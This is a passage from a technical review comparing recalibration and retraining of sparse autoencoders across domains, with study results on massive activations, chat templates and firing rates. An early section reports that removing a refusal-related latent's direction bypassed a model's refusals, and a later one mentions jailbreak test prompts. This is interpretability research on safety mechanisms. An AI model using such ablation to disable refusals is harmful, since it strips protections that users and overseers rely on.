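Each autoencoder did worse on the other's text, even though it used more latents there. A wrong offset or scale could produce the same pattern, so these figures alone do not show that the weights were the cause.

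The results on refusal are harder to attribute to biases and thresholds. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then compared it with the decoder direction of every latent. The chat-trained autoencoder had a latent much closer to the refusal direction than any in the Pile-trained one. This comparison does not depend on when the latents fire, so recalibration could not have changed it.

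They also fitted combinations of decoder directions to the refusal direction, and it took more than 32 latents from the Pile autoencoder to do better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder. The fit set new strengths for the latents, so wrong strengths cannot explain the difference. Misfiring could have had some influence, because they added latents to the fit in order of how differently the latents fired on harmful and harmless instructions.

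Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would do little to improve an autoencoder trained on it. The Pile autoencoder's closest latent to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The chat autoencoder's closest latent fired mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. Removing that latent's direction from the model bypassed refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction.

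The training text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the *base* model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. But the study covers only one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, and a much wider dictionary trained on the Pile might have learned a refusal latent.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, made a similar comparison on medical text. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. That is about an eightieth of the tokens Lieberum and colleagues used for a *Gemma Scope* autoencoder with 16,384 latents. At every L0, the medical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the *Gemma Scope* ones. The medical autoencoders had latents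 for infectious mononucleosis and for injuries to the femur, while the *Gemma Scope* latents that fired on medical text included one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an".

O'Neill and colleagues investigated what the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders were missing by fitting a linear map that predicts an autoencoder's error from the activation. If a dictionary lacks a direction, the error contains the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can predict. The errors of the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders were more predictable than those of the medical ones, as expected if the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries lacked more directions.

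A wrong scale would also make errors predictable. If every reconstruction were 10 percent too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation. O'Neill and colleagues checked for this by computing the single factor that best rescales the reconstructions, and it was close to 1 for both kinds of autoencoder. Missing directions are therefore the more likely explanation. Offsets in individual latents are still plausible, because the questions share a layout that could move the mean far from that of web text.

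### Adding directions while keeping the old ones

Retraining on one domain can damage an autoencoder on others. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured this damage and proposed a way around it, called SAE Boost. They freeze the original autoencoder and train a second, smaller one to predict the original's error:

e = x − x̂

new reconstruction = x̂ + ê

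The second autoencoder receives the same activation x as the first, but is trained to predict the error e, and its output is ê. It has no decoder bias and 1,024 latents, about five of which fire per token. Because the two autoencoders' outputs are added together, one can merge them into a single larger autoencoder in which the old latents work exactly as before.

The original autoencoder came from layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B and had learned from educational web pages, with an average of 50 active latents per token. Koriagin and colleagues adapted it to chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates, giving every method a billion tokens from each domain. Besides SAE Boost, they tried three alternatives:

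- Full fine-tuning trains all the weights on the new domain.
- Added latents extend the dictionary by 1,024 latents, and only these are trained.
- Stitching fine-tunes a full copy, then moves the 1,024 latents that changed most into the original.

The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for each. The last column shows the range on general web text after adaptation to each of the three domains.

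| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.429 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 0.281 |
| SAE Boost | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.226 | 0.281 |
| Added latents | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.226 | 0.284–0.292 |
| Stitching | 0.410 | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.281–0.298 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.150 | 0.483–0.552 |

Full fine-tuning worked best on the new domains by a wide margin, but it nearly doubled the error on general text. SAE Boost achieved between half and three-quarters of that improvement with almost no forgetting. Adding latents reconstructed the new domains about as well as SAE Boost, but with more latents active per token (71 on Russian, compared with 62).

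Stitching barely helped, and Koriagin and colleagues think this is because the latents that changed most still carry traces of their old role in general text. Fine-tuned latents have also adapted to one another, so moving a thousand of them into the old dictionary may break combinations that worked in the copy.

SAE Boost leaves the old latents unchanged, so all of its gain comes from the new ones. Some of these clearly represent concepts that the old dictionary lacked. For example, the three old latents closest to a new latent for oxygen in chemical contexts concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. Other new latents were more similar to old ones. The closest match for a new latent for energy values in chemistry was an old latent for chemical reaction terms.

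A bias may still be able to provide some of the gain. If the mean of the activations has shifted, part of the original autoencoder's error is the same on every token. The second autoencoder has no decoder bias, so it can correct that part only with latents that fire on almost every token. The firing rates of the new latents would show how much of their contribution is this constant correction.

Thresholds may also explain part of the forgetting. After training, Koriagin and colleagues replaced the BatchTopK rule with fixed thresholds set on the training text. After full fine-tuning on a new domain, L0 on general text rose from 50 to between 66 and 95. The fine-tuned thresholds evidently didn't suit general text, and refitting them on that text would at least bring L0 back down. But the error rose even with the extra latents, so the directions must also have become worse for general text.

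SAE Boost needs far more data than the 5 million tokens that repaired the Mistral autoencoder on chat activations. When the second autoencoder was trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31 percent. This interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens.

### Does retraining recover useful concepts?

Better reconstruction matters little if the latents people need are still missing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), they compared autoencoder latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained the classifiers on 4,046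 labelled prompts. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that the classifiers had not seen.

On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe had an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of over 0.999. The best single latent from the original *Gemma Scope* autoencoder did much worse, and fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

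Smith and colleagues tried several ways of retraining, including starting from scratch on chat data, fine-tuning the existing autoencoder, and resetting some of its latents before fine-tuning. The methods performed about the same on this task. Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an existing autoencoder on a modest amount of chat data because it is the easiest option.

Recalibration would probably have improved AUROC less than fine-tuning did. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks the prompts, and changing a latent's bias or scale doesn't change the ranking of its nonzero values. Moving the threshold can change the ranking only by switching the latent on or off for some prompts. So recalibration could match the gain from fine-tuning only if the old dictionary already had a good latent for harmful intent that was inactive on many harmful prompts.

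Retraining has limits too. Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. On the unfamiliar prompts, probes on the original autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 below a probe on the raw activations. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat narrowed this gap only to 0.039. Most of the lost information was therefore still missing, which suggests that it was lost for reasons other than the domain shift.

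In a published exchange about the study, Marks objects that such tests provide little evidence about an autoencoder's quality. Even if latents broke activations down perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. This objection weakens the comparison between latents and probes more than the comparison between the original and fine-tuned autoencoders, since both autoencoders were evaluated on the same test.

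Google DeepMind has since made fine-tuning its standard method. For the first *Gemma Scope*, it trained the chat autoencoders on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues start each chat autoencoder from a copy of the base model's autoencoder and train it further on conversations. The prompts come from two public datasets, and the matching Gemma model generates the replies. They report that starting from the base autoencoder speeds up training, keeps the sparsity calibration stable and makes the two autoencoders directly comparable.

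Comparisons of a latent are less exact when the autoencoder is fine-tuned than when it is frozen. The latent keeps its index in the dictionary, but fine-tuning can rotate both its encoder and decoder directions. A comparison between the original and fine-tuned versions should therefore start with a check of how far those directions have moved.

### Retraining part of the weights

Full retraining and recalibration are not the only options. One can freeze the encoder and refit only the decoder. If the latents' values stay fixed, this is an ordinary linear regression, which finds the matrix W that minimises

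Σ ‖x_i − b_dec − W f(x_i)‖²

over the target tokens. For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, W has about 37.7 million entries, half of the total weights.

A new decoder helps when a missing concept appears with one that the encoder already detects. In the three-entry example, suppose the chemistry concept always accompanies the first latent's concept in a fixed proportion. The first latent's direction can then change from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1.5), which reconstructs the token (2, 0, 3) exactly. If the two concepts occur independently, no latent's value carries information about the chemistry concept, so the regression can't recover it.

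Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, used this method to make image generators safer. They trained autoencoders to encode the difference between a model's activations on a safe prompt and on a harmful version of it, using six categories of harmful prompts. They then froze the encoder and adapted the decoder to a few examples from a seventh category, sexual content. They used the autoencoders to steer the image generator FLUX.1 Dev away from unsafe images. The table shows the share of unsafe images before and after they adapted the decoder, at three positions in the model.

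| Position | New category | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 13.9% → 12.9% | 19.7% → 20.5% |
| Middle blocks | 16.2% → 11.8% | 24.3% → 18.9% |
| Late blocks | 15.9% → 14.7% | 21.8% → 24.4% |

The new category improved at every position, so the frozen encoder still detected something useful there. But the overall share of unsafe images rose at two of the three positions. The experiment measures images rather than latents, and does not separate the effect of new decoder directions from that of a new decoder bias.

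The other partial method comes from work on language models. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, fine-tuned already trained autoencoders on 25 million tokens, training them to preserve the language model's next-token predictions as well as reconstruct its activations. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the rise in loss that the reconstructions had caused.

Karvonen then tried much smaller corrections on a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. One was a linear adapter, which leaves the autoencoder unchanged and corrects its output:

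y = x̂ + UVx̂

Here U and V are narrow matrices, so the correction can point in only a few directions. It achieved about 60 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning. A low-rank update to the autoencoder's own weights achieved more than half of the gain with a rank of 2, which allows changes along only two directions in each matrix. Adding a linear adapter to an already fine-tuned autoencoder brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that the methods all correct much the same error, and that this error is simple.

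That conclusion also supports recalibration. If the rank-2 update covers both matrices, it has about 270,000 parameters, compared with 302 million in the matrices themselves and about 68,000 in the autoencoder's biases. Much of the damage to a language model's predictions can evidently come from an error that takes very few parameters to fix. A shift in the mean would be an even simpler error of this kind.

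The analogy is limited because Karvonen's experiment involved no domain shift. Karvonen trained and tested on the Pile, which the autoencoder had already learned from. The biases were therefore already fitted to that data, and the remaining error arose because good reconstruction and good next-token prediction are different goals. The adapters also make a correction that depends on the token, whereas a decoder bias adds the same vector for every token.

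A lower loss did not reliably mean better latents. On the *SAEBench* tests, fine-tuning ReLU autoencoders made individual latents match known concepts better, but it made the autoencoders worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The TopK autoencoders changed less, and in no consistent direction.

### The missing baseline

None of these studies includes an autoencoder with frozen weights and refitted biases, thresholds and input scale. Most of them compare an untouched autoencoder with a retrained one, but retraining sets new biases and thresholds as well as new weights. The measured improvement is therefore a sum:

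gain from retraining = gain from recalibration + further gain from new weights

The studies measure only the total gain from full fine-tuning. Koriagin and colleagues used it to cut the unexplained variance on Russian text by more than two-thirds, but some unknown part of that reduction may not have required new directions.

The original autoencoder used 57 latents per token on Russian, compared with 50 on general text. Raising a threshold shared by all latents to restore the old L0 would turn off some of these latents and probably increase the error. A large gain from recalibration would therefore have to come mainly from correcting the offset or scale, or from redistributing firings between latents. Refitting only the biases, thresholds and input scale on the same Russian text, before retraining any weights, would show how much of the gain they can provide.

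## Is the shift one offset and scale shared by all tokens?

One offset and one scale can undo a shift without new weights only if every token's activations have moved in the same way. A few tokens at the start of a text or in a chat template often behave differently from the rest, and some changes to a model also alter directions in activation space.

### A few very long activations

The 2024 transfer experiments on Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B excluded the activations with the largest norms because the autoencoders reconstructed them badly. To find out where these activations came from, the researchers rescaled each model's activations to a standard average norm, then searched 100,000 tokens of the Pile for those whose activation norms exceeded a cutoff.

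| Model | Tokens above the cutoff | Type of token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 0.05% | All start-of-text |
| Qwen chat | 0.17% | 29% start-of-text, 71% others in the first ten positions |
| Gemma base and chat | 0.19% | All start-of-text |
| Mistral base | 0.19% | 63% start-of-text, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral chat | 0.22% | 53% start-of-text, 46% newlines |

Chat training did not shift all tokens in the same way in Qwen. The base model had about 49 tokens above the cutoff, all at the start of a text. The chat model had about 169, which works out to the same 49 plus 120 other early tokens. A common scale can't explain the extra 120, because the experimenters had already matched the average lengths. Chat training probably changed something specific to those positions.

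Including these few tokens raised the Mistral base autoencoder's L0 on the chat model from 126 to 170, and its fraction of variance unexplained from 0.39 to 0.68. If these 0.22 percent of tokens caused the whole difference in L0, they each activated about 20,000 of the autoencoder's 131,000 latents on average. Refitting a shared threshold to bring the average L0 back down would turn off correct latents on ordinary tokens to compensate for a few hundred abnormal tokens.

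### How a few tokens distort the input scale

Suppose ordinary activations have length 1 in both domains, and every text opens with one token whose activation has length 100. Source texts are 1,000 tokens long and target texts are 100. The correct scale α is 1 because no ordinary activation has changed, but two of the obvious estimates are far off.

| Measure of typical length | Source | Target | Estimated α |
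|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square | 3.3 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square without opening tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An α of 3 would shrink every ordinary activation to a third of its proper size. With biases at zero, a pre-activation of 6 would drop to 2, and a latent with a threshold of 3 would stop firing. The offset would also be wrong. If the opening tokens all point the same way, they add a vector of length 0.1 to the source mean and one of length 1 to the target mean. Recentring would then subtract a vector of length 0.9 from every ordinary token, although none of them has moved.

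Using the median avoids the problem without the need to identify the unusual tokens. Masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the calculation, works only if it leaves out the right ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the first position removes nearly all the variance that the long activations cause. But when Delisle and Tan ran the model without adding a start-of-text token, one direction still accounted for 91 percent of the variance after they masked the first position. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction accounted for 67 percent of the variance after masking the first position, and 15 percent after masking all special tokens.

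A cutoff based on length adapts better to such differences, but it needs checking at each layer. On Qwen3-8B, cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens in layers 7 and 18, but in layer 30 the highest cutoff removed none.

Lieberum and colleagues excluded the tokens that open the user's turn from the training data for their chat-model autoencoders, so a sample for recalibrating them should also exclude those tokens.

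### What massive activations do to an autoencoder

Activations with very large norms usually result from massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries at a few positions. These create attention sinks, which are tokens that later tokens draw on heavily through attention, whatever the text is about. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance.

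Researchers trained several autoencoders on each model, changing only the random initialization, and checked whether each latent had a close match in the other runs. They also ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when each was removed. In the five most affected models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important latents had a match, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all latents.

They traced this to the TopK rule, which limits how many latents fire but not how strongly. A single latent can rebuild the dominant direction, but so can several latents that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel. Each training run finds a different combination. Penalizing the size of the latents' values in GPT-2's autoencoders raised the share of top latents with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

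Refitting thresholds one latent at a time could upset these combinations. In each dictionary, 38 to 106 latents, about 1 percent of the live ones, together reconstructed the dominant direction. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay *outside* that direction. This raised the loss by 88 to 100 percent as much as removing the whole latent did, which is consistent with those parts normally cancelling across latents. A new threshold that silenced one latent in such a group could raise the loss in the same way.

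Massive activations can also make an autoencoder appear to fail on a new domain when it has not. Delisle and Tan ran a published autoencoder for Pythia-160M on the same collection of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. For the longest pieces, they joined documents with separators.

| Tokens per piece | Variance along the dominant direction | FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
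| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The overall score became five times worse as the pieces grew longer, while reconstruction outside the dominant direction improved slightly. The score changed mainly because the average included fewer massive activations. Someone who moved this autoencoder from short messages to long documents might therefore try to fix it unnecessarily.

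An autoencoder can also work well on ordinary tokens and fail on the few with very long activations. Delisle and Tan trained one on GPT-2 activations, excluding any longer than ten times the median. On ordinary tokens, it left 9.3 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.4 percent for a standard autoencoder. On all tokens, its error was 3.5 times that of always predicting the mean, and the model's loss with the reconstructions was 5.32 instead of 4.11. The simplest remedy is to leave the original activations in place on those few tokens. On Qwen-2.5-7B, training without the long activations also increased the error on ordinary tokens.

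Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the input, train an autoencoder on what remains, and add the removed part back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by between 0.8 and 33.9 percent. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top latents then had a match in other runs. The method stores a separate coefficient for every token, which a shared offset and scale can't reproduce. It also requires retraining, because some latents in a frozen autoencoder rely on the removed part of the input.

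The problem depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction accounted for only 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top latents already had a match.

### Chat templates and surrounding text

A token's activation also depends on the text before it, so the way researchers assemble their sample matters. They often join documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length, which can place a conversation directly after unrelated text. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes FAST, which runs each conversation separately with its own chat template. The paper compares FAST with training on blocks of the Pile and on blocks of chat data, with each autoencoder trained on about 41 million tokens.

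FAST helped most on the special tokens of the chat template. For these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on blocks of the Pile gave 23 times the squared error of FAST, and training on blocks of chat data gave 1.8 times. So most of the improvement came from using chat data, and a smaller part from keeping conversations separate.

Li and colleagues limited both methods to 2,048 tokens of context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with training on blocks of chat data, FAST cut reconstruction error by about 35 percent across all tokens and by about 83 percent on special tokens. Even after training on the right data, the error on special tokens was still five times the overall error.

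The comparison somewhat favours FAST, because the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. FAST also trained all the weights, so the comparison can't show what new biases alone would have achieved. But it suggests that a recalibration sample should consist of separate conversations in their real template. Activations from conversations joined into blocks could give the wrong mean and scale even if the words were the same.

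### Separate corrections for different tokens

If different kinds of token have moved differently, one could give each kind its own offset and scale:

x′ = α_c x + δ_c

Here c is the token's class, such as newline, template marker or ordinary word. In Gemma 2 2B, each class adds only 2,305 numbers. The correction is exact for a class if all its tokens have moved in the same way.

The drawback of using different offsets for different tokens is that a latent's value no longer depends on the activation alone. If a newline and a word have the same activation in the new domain, a latent may fire on one and not the other. Someone who has worked out what the latent means from ordinary words therefore can't assume that it means the same on newlines.

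The choice of centre also matters. A latent for newlines responds to what newlines have in common, which is largely their average activation. Moving every class to one shared mean would silence it. The safer method matches each class to the same class in the source domain:

δ_c = μ′_c − α_c μ_c

If the source domain was plain web text, chat markers have no source mean, so their shift can't be calculated. Each marker before the user's prompt also has the same activation in every conversation, so its spread is zero and can't be used to estimate scale.

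Dividing tokens into "early" and "late" classes would also be somewhat arbitrary, because there is no obvious boundary between them. Lieberum and colleagues measured error by position in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, the error rose and then gradually levelled off. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For feed-forward outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly.

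Some dictionaries already separate the classes. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents for the dominant direction that fired almost exclusively on the start-of-text token. Changing their thresholds would hardly affect ordinary text. These latents would look dead in a sample that masked the start-of-text token, so anyone refitting thresholds on such a sample should leave their thresholds unchanged.

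For most purposes, it seems best to use one correction for ordinary tokens and pass the few extreme activations through unchanged. This is less suitable for research on the template itself. Li and colleagues found that moderately strengthening latents for special tokens improved a model's answers, but strengthening them too much made the answers repetitive. Those positions can therefore be worth studying, and an autoencoder trained on them would be more useful for that than one that skips them.

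### When directions change too

Even ordinary tokens may not share one offset and scale. Researchers can check this with matched activations from two versions of a model. They can fit an offset, then an offset and a scale, then a scale for each entry, and finally a full matrix, and measure the error each fit leaves on held-out text.

For the offset alone, the calculation is short. If d is the change in a token's activation, a common offset explains this share of the total squared change:

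‖average of d‖² / average of ‖d‖²

Suppose the average change vector has length 3, while the root-mean-square length of the changes is 5. A common offset then explains 9/25, or 36 percent, of the mean squared change, and the other 64 percent varies from token to token.

If only the text is new, there are no matching pairs of activations to compare. But if x′ = αx + δ, the variance along every direction must be α² times its old value. One can check this by measuring the target's variance along the source's principal components. If it has doubled along some and halved along others, no single scale will fit. Equal ratios would support a shared offset and scale but not prove it, since different distributions can have the same variances.

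Experiments with different models show how far a full matrix can go. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between small and large models of the same family. One map, Px + b, turns the large model's activations into the small model's. Another, Qx + c, goes the other way. Putting the small model's autoencoder between the two gives a new autoencoder for the large model:

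W_enc′ = W_enc P

b_enc′ = b_enc + W_enc b

W_dec′ = Q W_dec

b_dec′ = Q b_dec + c

These formulas apply to an autoencoder that does not subtract its decoder bias from the input. The offsets b and c change only the biases, while the matrices P and Q change the directions that latents detect and reconstruct. A uniform shift is the special case in which P divides every activation by α and Q multiplies it by α.

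| Small model → large model | FVU on small model | FVU on large model | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 |

Even with full matrices, the unexplained variance at least doubled. In Gemma, L0 only changed from 77 to 75, which would not have revealed this increase. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the transferred dictionary could cover at most 2,304 of the larger Gemma model's 3,584 dimensions. Fine-tuning should usually be an easier case, because it leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. Chen and colleagues excluded special tokens and did not test chat templates, so their maps only had to fit the easier tokens.

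The transferred dictionaries were still good starting points. In the Pythia pair, training from one took 30 to 50 percent less computation than training from scratch to explain about 90 percent of the variance. In GPT-2, latents for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A good average fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular latent transferred well.

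Removing weights from a model can be much less disruptive. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili set half the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to zero. They compared the original autoencoders, with no map or correction, with new ones trained on the compressed models. The table gives the share of variance explained in layer 12 of Gemma.

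| Activations | Original autoencoder | New autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.631 | 0.750 |

On the residual stream, the new autoencoder explained only 1.6 percentage points more, so even a perfect offset and scale could have helped little. On the feed-forward output, it explained 12 points more, so recalibration could help more there. Gupte and colleagues did not fit an offset or scale, so it is unclear how much of those 12 points depends on new directions.

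### A staged test

The most direct way to compare recalibration with retraining is to add one kind of change at a time and measure each result on target documents that played no part in the fitting:

1. Apply the frozen autoencoder.
2. Recentre the input.
3. Correct the scale.
4. Refit the thresholds.
5. Train all the biases, thresholds and the input scale together.
6. Train all the weights as well.

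None of these steps requires labelled data. *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (2026) describes a similar method for image networks. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and refits only the coefficients that control sparsity, using a small set of unlabelled corrupted images.

If E₀ is the error of the frozen autoencoder, E_j the error at a later stage and E_full the error after training all the weights, the share of the gap closed is

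(E₀ − E_j) / (E₀ − E_full)

The following numbers are invented to show how to read it.

| Stage | FVU | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.40 | 0% |
| Recentred | 0.33 | 35% |
| Rescaled | 0.32 | 40% |
| Thresholds refitted | 0.30 | 50% |
| All cheap parameters trained | 0.28 | 60% |
| All weights trained | 0.20 | 100% |

In this example, a common offset accounts for about a third of the gap, and scale matters little. The last 40 percent of the gap closes only when the weights can change, which suggests new or rotated directions. If new thresholds helped a lot but recentring and rescaling didn't help at all, the shift would probably differ between latents in ways that a common correction can't capture.

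The gain from each correction depends on the order in which the corrections are made, since thresholds can partly compensate for an uncorrected offset. Every score should come with its L0, because an autoencoder can lower its error by using more latents. It also helps to report results separately for ordinary tokens, special tokens and activations with very large norms. Otherwise, a correction that helps only a few hundred extreme tokens could look like an improvement on all tokens.

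The percentage of the gap closed is unreliable when the gap is small. On the compressed Gemma model's residual stream, the gap was 0.016, so a measurement error of 0.005 would change the percentage by about 31 points. There was no gap to close in the language model's loss, which the original autoencoder raised by 0.109 and the newly trained one by 0.172. The raw errors should therefore appear alongside the percentages.

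The final stage also needs a control, because training the weights for longer might improve an autoencoder even on its original domain. Training a second copy on the same number of source tokens and testing it on other source documents would measure this gain.

Recalibration can also do harm when the shift is small. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) removed some of the weights from networks whose units fire when their input crosses a fixed threshold, then re-estimated the normalisation statistics from 2,000 target samples. This helped when more than about 40 percent of the weights had been removed, a level at which the shift could leave whole layers silent or constantly firing. Below that level, the noise in the new estimates outweighed the small shift they were meant to correct. Repeating the fit on different samples of documents would reveal the same problem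 in a sparse autoencoder. If the estimated offset varies between samples by as much as its own length, it is better to keep the old constants.

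## Is a changed firing rate an error or a real difference between domains?

Refitting a latent's threshold requires a target, such as its firing rate on the source domain. That rate is right for the new domain only if the latent's concept is equally common in both.

### When a concept becomes more common

Suppose a concept is present on 1 percent of source tokens and 30 percent of target tokens, and its latent fires on exactly those tokens. If the threshold is raised until the latent fires on only 1 percent of target tokens, the latent will fire on at most one in thirty of the target tokens that have the concept.

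Matching the old rate also moves the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for tokens without the concept and on 10 for tokens with it. If π is the share of tokens with the concept, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is

θ = 5 + (1/10) ln((1 − π)/π)

This gives a threshold of 5.46 on the source domain and 5.08 on the target, so the threshold should fall slightly when the concept becomes more common. Matching the old firing rate instead raises it to about 11.8, which is higher than most pre-activations on the concept's tokens.

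If the concept falls from 30 percent of tokens to 1 percent, matching the old firing rate lowers the threshold until at least 29 of every 30 firings are false. If the concept is absent from the new domain, every firing is false.

The firing rate alone can't show whether a latent is misfiring, because it combines three quantities:

firing rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

A latent's recall is the share of tokens with its concept on which it fires, and its false-positive rate is the share of tokens without the concept on which it fires. Suppose a latent has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and its concept is on 1 percent of source tokens. It fires on about 1 percent of source tokens but 10 percent of target tokens. If the concept is on 10.4 percent of target tokens, 99 percent of the firings there are correct. If the concept is still on 1 percent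 of target tokens and an offset has raised the false-positive rate to 9.1 percent, only about 10 percent are correct. Reading 20 of the target tokens on which the latent fires would usually distinguish the two cases, since about 20 would be correct in the first and about two in the second.

### What recentring removes

When a concept becomes more common, the mean also moves. If the concept has magnitude 10, the mean along its direction rises from 0.1 to 3.0. Recentring subtracts this rise of 2.9 from every token, as if it were an offset.

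Tokens with the concept then have an average pre-activation of 7.1 instead of 10. With the threshold still at 5.46, the latent does not fire on about 5 percent of them. The decoder bias adds 2.9 back to every reconstruction. This restores the concept's correct strength where the latent fires, but raises the squared error by about 8.4 on each of the 70 percent of tokens that lack the concept.

The pre-activations of other latents change too. If a latent's encoder direction has a cosine of −0.5 with the concept, its pre-activation rises by 1.45 on every token. In the earlier bell-curve example with a threshold of 3, that would raise the firing rate from 0.13 percent to about 6 percent.

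Simon and colleagues treat the mean's contribution to a pre-activation as the same for every input. This is reasonable within one domain, but the mean can change between domains because some concepts are more common in the new one, and that part of the change reflects a real difference in content.

Estimating a latent's offset from its median pre-activation reduces the problem. In this example, the median rises by about 0.55 instead of 2.9. But once more than half of the tokens have the concept, the median jumps to the pre-activations of those tokens, and the estimate fails.

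Running the same text through a base model and its fine-tuned version doesn't fully settle whether a changed firing rate is an error. The fine-tuned model may represent a concept on tokens where the base model did not, and recentring would then remove part of that real difference.

### Firing rates as evidence about the data

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in firing rates to describe how datasets differ. The method runs two datasets through the same model and autoencoder, then compares the share of documents on which each latent fires. The paper tests it on film descriptions from different genres and on model-written answers in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the five latents with the largest differences matched the known difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average score was 0.75 for the films and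 0.8 for the tones.

They also compared replies from Grok-4 with those from nine other models. Judging by the latents, Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguities and invited further interaction. A language model that read the replies confirmed both differences, which were 20 and 46 percentage points. Most of this evidence would have disappeared if the thresholds had been refitted on each model's replies so that each latent fired equally often for every model.

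These tests cover only the largest differences among about 61,500 latents, so many smaller differences could still be errors. In addition, the autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, so its latents were less likely to misfire on chatbot replies than on an unfamiliar domain. *LatentDiff* (2026) takes a related approach to images, comparing how densely two datasets fill the space of latents to find the most distinctive examples.

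Even a very high firing rate may be correct. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that many dense (frequently firing) latents carry meaningful information, such as a token's position or part of speech.

### What unfamiliar inputs do to latents

Latents can also fire more often because the language model itself has trouble with the input. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, then trained autoencoders on its activations. Putting a typo in every word made nearly 30 percent more latents fire. More latents also fired when Llama 3.1 8B was given exam questions with typos, and typos in 5 percent of words lowered its accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 percent.

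It is hard to say whether these extra firings are errors. A typo adds no new concept to a story, so someone labelling the text would count the extra firings as false. But Suresh and colleagues argue that the language model itself has activated irrelevant concepts. If they are right, the latents correctly reflect the model's internal state, and raising their thresholds would hide a real weakness in the model. The drop in accuracy fits this explanation, but some of the extra firings could come from the autoencoder.

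Suresh and colleagues use the extra firings to detect unfamiliar inputs, with a measure they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ f_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

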